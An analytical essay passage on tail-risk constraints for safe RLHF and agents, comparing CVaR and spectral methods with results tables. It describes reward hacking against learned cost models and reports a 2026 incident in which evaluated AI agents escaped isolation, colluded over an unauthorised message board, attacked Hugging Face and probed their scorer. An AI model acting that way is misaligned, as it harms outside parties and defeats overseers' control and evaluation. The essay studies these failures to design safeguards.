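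*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a tail-risk constraint. Its method maximises helpfulness while requiring the distribution of harm costs to improve on that of a reference model. It measures improvement by taking how far the new model's cost falls below the reference model's at each quantile, then computing a weighted average over all quantiles. Concentrating the weights on the top quantiles gives a CVaR version, and other weights correspond to other spectral measures. The paper compares this method with Safe RLHF, which limits the mean harm cost, using the same reward and cost models for both on Qwen2.5-3B.

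The table shows the share of responses that the cost model rated safe. It also shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged a response less or more harmful than Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Training | Rated safe | Less harmful | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF (mean limit) | 93% | – | – |
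| Equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |

Replacing a limit on mean harm with CVaR weights cut the share of unsafe responses from 7% to 3% but somewhat reduced helpfulness. Power weights did nearly as well on safety and matched Safe RLHF on helpfulness. On HarmBench, a fair test of distribution shift, the advantage of the power weights is larger than the noise, but that of the CVaR weights is not, with standard deviations of 7 to 8 points over three runs. Most of the gain over the reference model came from having any harm constraint at all.

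The constraint can also miss catastrophes because it counts improvements and ignores deteriorations. Suppose that the reference model has a cost of 20 in its worst 10% of responses, a new model has a cost of 1,000 in its worst 1%, and all other responses have zero cost. With CVaR weights on the worst 10%, the improvement is 0.09 × 20 / 0.1 = 18, well above the required 10, but the CVaR has risen from 20 to 100. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only when the deteriorations vanish, and report that the deteriorations typically approach zero near convergence. A designer could avoid the problem by constraining the difference in CVaR directly.

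*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) applies a nested risk measure to direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) extends tail-risk control from single responses to agents that carry out multi-step tasks. It sets one risk budget for all the steps, measures the tail with a spectral risk measure, and reports fewer rare, costly failures with little loss of usefulness. Because it estimates the tail by sampling, a failure that is missing from the sample does not count against the budget.

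### An optimiser that works against the cost signal

Every cost model makes mistakes, and CVaR can magnify their effect. If one response in 1,000 should have a cost of 100 but the model gives it 0, the mean is too low by 0.1, but the CVaR at ε = 0.01 can be too low by 10. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* bounds the total performance lost during learning when an adversary flips some of the human preference labels. Lowering the tail fraction from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the part of the bound due to ordinary noise by 10 and the part due to flipped labels by 100. Giving less weight to comparisons in poorly understood directions reduced the loss under all four attacks tested.

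Unlike random errors, training can push a policy toward harm that the cost model misses. At λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, avoiding 50 units of harm above η is worth 500 units of reward. Causing the same harm in a way that the cost model scores as 0 is worth just as much, and may sacrifice less reward elsewhere. A stricter constraint therefore increases both the pressure to avoid harm and the pressure to cause harm that goes unmeasured.

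The mis-scored share also does not stay at one in 1,000. If the agent learns to take that route in 20% of episodes, the measured CVaR remains 0 but the true CVaR is 100. The robustness guarantee does not help, because it bounds only the measured cost.

Liu and colleagues list their reliance on a learned model as a limitation, since training against one can produce reward hacking, which raises the score without improving the behaviour. As a partial check, they had a different language model judge the responses, and the ranking of methods mostly held. Chittepu and colleagues calculated the share of safe responses with the same cost model they trained against, so the HarmBench results are more independent evidence.

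### A break-in by agents under evaluation

An incident in July 2026 is a concrete test of the premises. During an evaluation of cyber skills, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

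A tail constraint on those agents would have needed to assign a cost to attacking an outside company and record that cost in time. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A cost recorded at the end of each episode would have missed the attack. The apparent motive is another problem, because agents that investigate a scorer might also investigate whatever calculates their cost.

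The designer would also have had little reason to expect the event in training, since the agents were meant to have no way to communicate or to reach outside targets. Once they could, the behaviour was common, occurring in 700 of 1,200 cases (58%). At ε = 0.01, the guarantee against shift covers a jump to 58% only if at least 0.58% of training episodes contained such an attack.

The incident also violates an assumption behind the five premises. Estimates and confidence bounds treat episodes as independent draws, but these agents worked together. Counting each agent as an episode gives 1,200 observations of one event. Counting the whole group as one episode is more accurate, but a batch of 10,000 episodes would then need 12 million agents.

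### The case for using the constraint anyway

The strongest reply to these objections is that, even if they are right, most harms are far more common than one in a million. Toxic replies, wrong advice, hard braking and excess energy use appear in every batch and vary in severity. For such harms, the premises about sampling and scoring mostly hold, and the question becomes whether limiting the tail works better than limiting the mean.

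A tail-risk constraint gives no more protection than a limit on mean cost when the only cost is a rare catastrophe. If every episode costs either 0 or M and M is rare, a CVaR limit of 100 at ε = 0.01 is the same constraint as a mean limit of 1. The two differ when episodes also have ordinary costs. An agent that must incur a cost of 20 in every episode to do its job breaks the mean limit of 1, but the CVaR limit still allows the worst 1% of episodes to average 80 more than that. The tail constraint is therefore most useful when frequent, tolerable costs occur alongside less frequent, worse ones.

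The experiments support tail-risk constraints for moderate tails. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a policy trained at a tail fraction of 0.9, which is almost the mean, scored 5.57 on the worst 20% of responses, while a policy trained at 0.1 scored 8.48. The policy trained at 0.1 also did slightly better on the worst 80%, scoring 9.14 against 8.74. Tail training did not lower the score there, but the objective measured only harm, so the score would not have shown a loss of helpfulness. The worst-10% costs measured by Tetteh and Fleming suggest that limits on the mean can also leave bad tails in robotics.

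There is less evidence that CVaR constraints fix such tails than the number of algorithms suggests. Tetteh and Fleming observe that *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* sets its multiplier using the CVaR of episode costs but reports only mean costs in its Safety-Gymnasium tables. They leave open when training can make the tail safe without eliminating the reward.

Graded costs can still reduce the risk of some catastrophes if the designer puts a cost on the steps that lead to them. A robot that rarely speeds near people is less likely to kill someone, and speeding happens often enough to sample. In the Hugging Face incident, the attack might never have appeared in training, but agents posted over 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and each was a small violation that could be counted. A cost on these messages would have given a tail constraint data before any attack took place. It would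 also have rewarded agents for finding an unmonitored channel, so the designer would still need a barrier that does not depend on the cost signal, such as blocking the agents' network connections.
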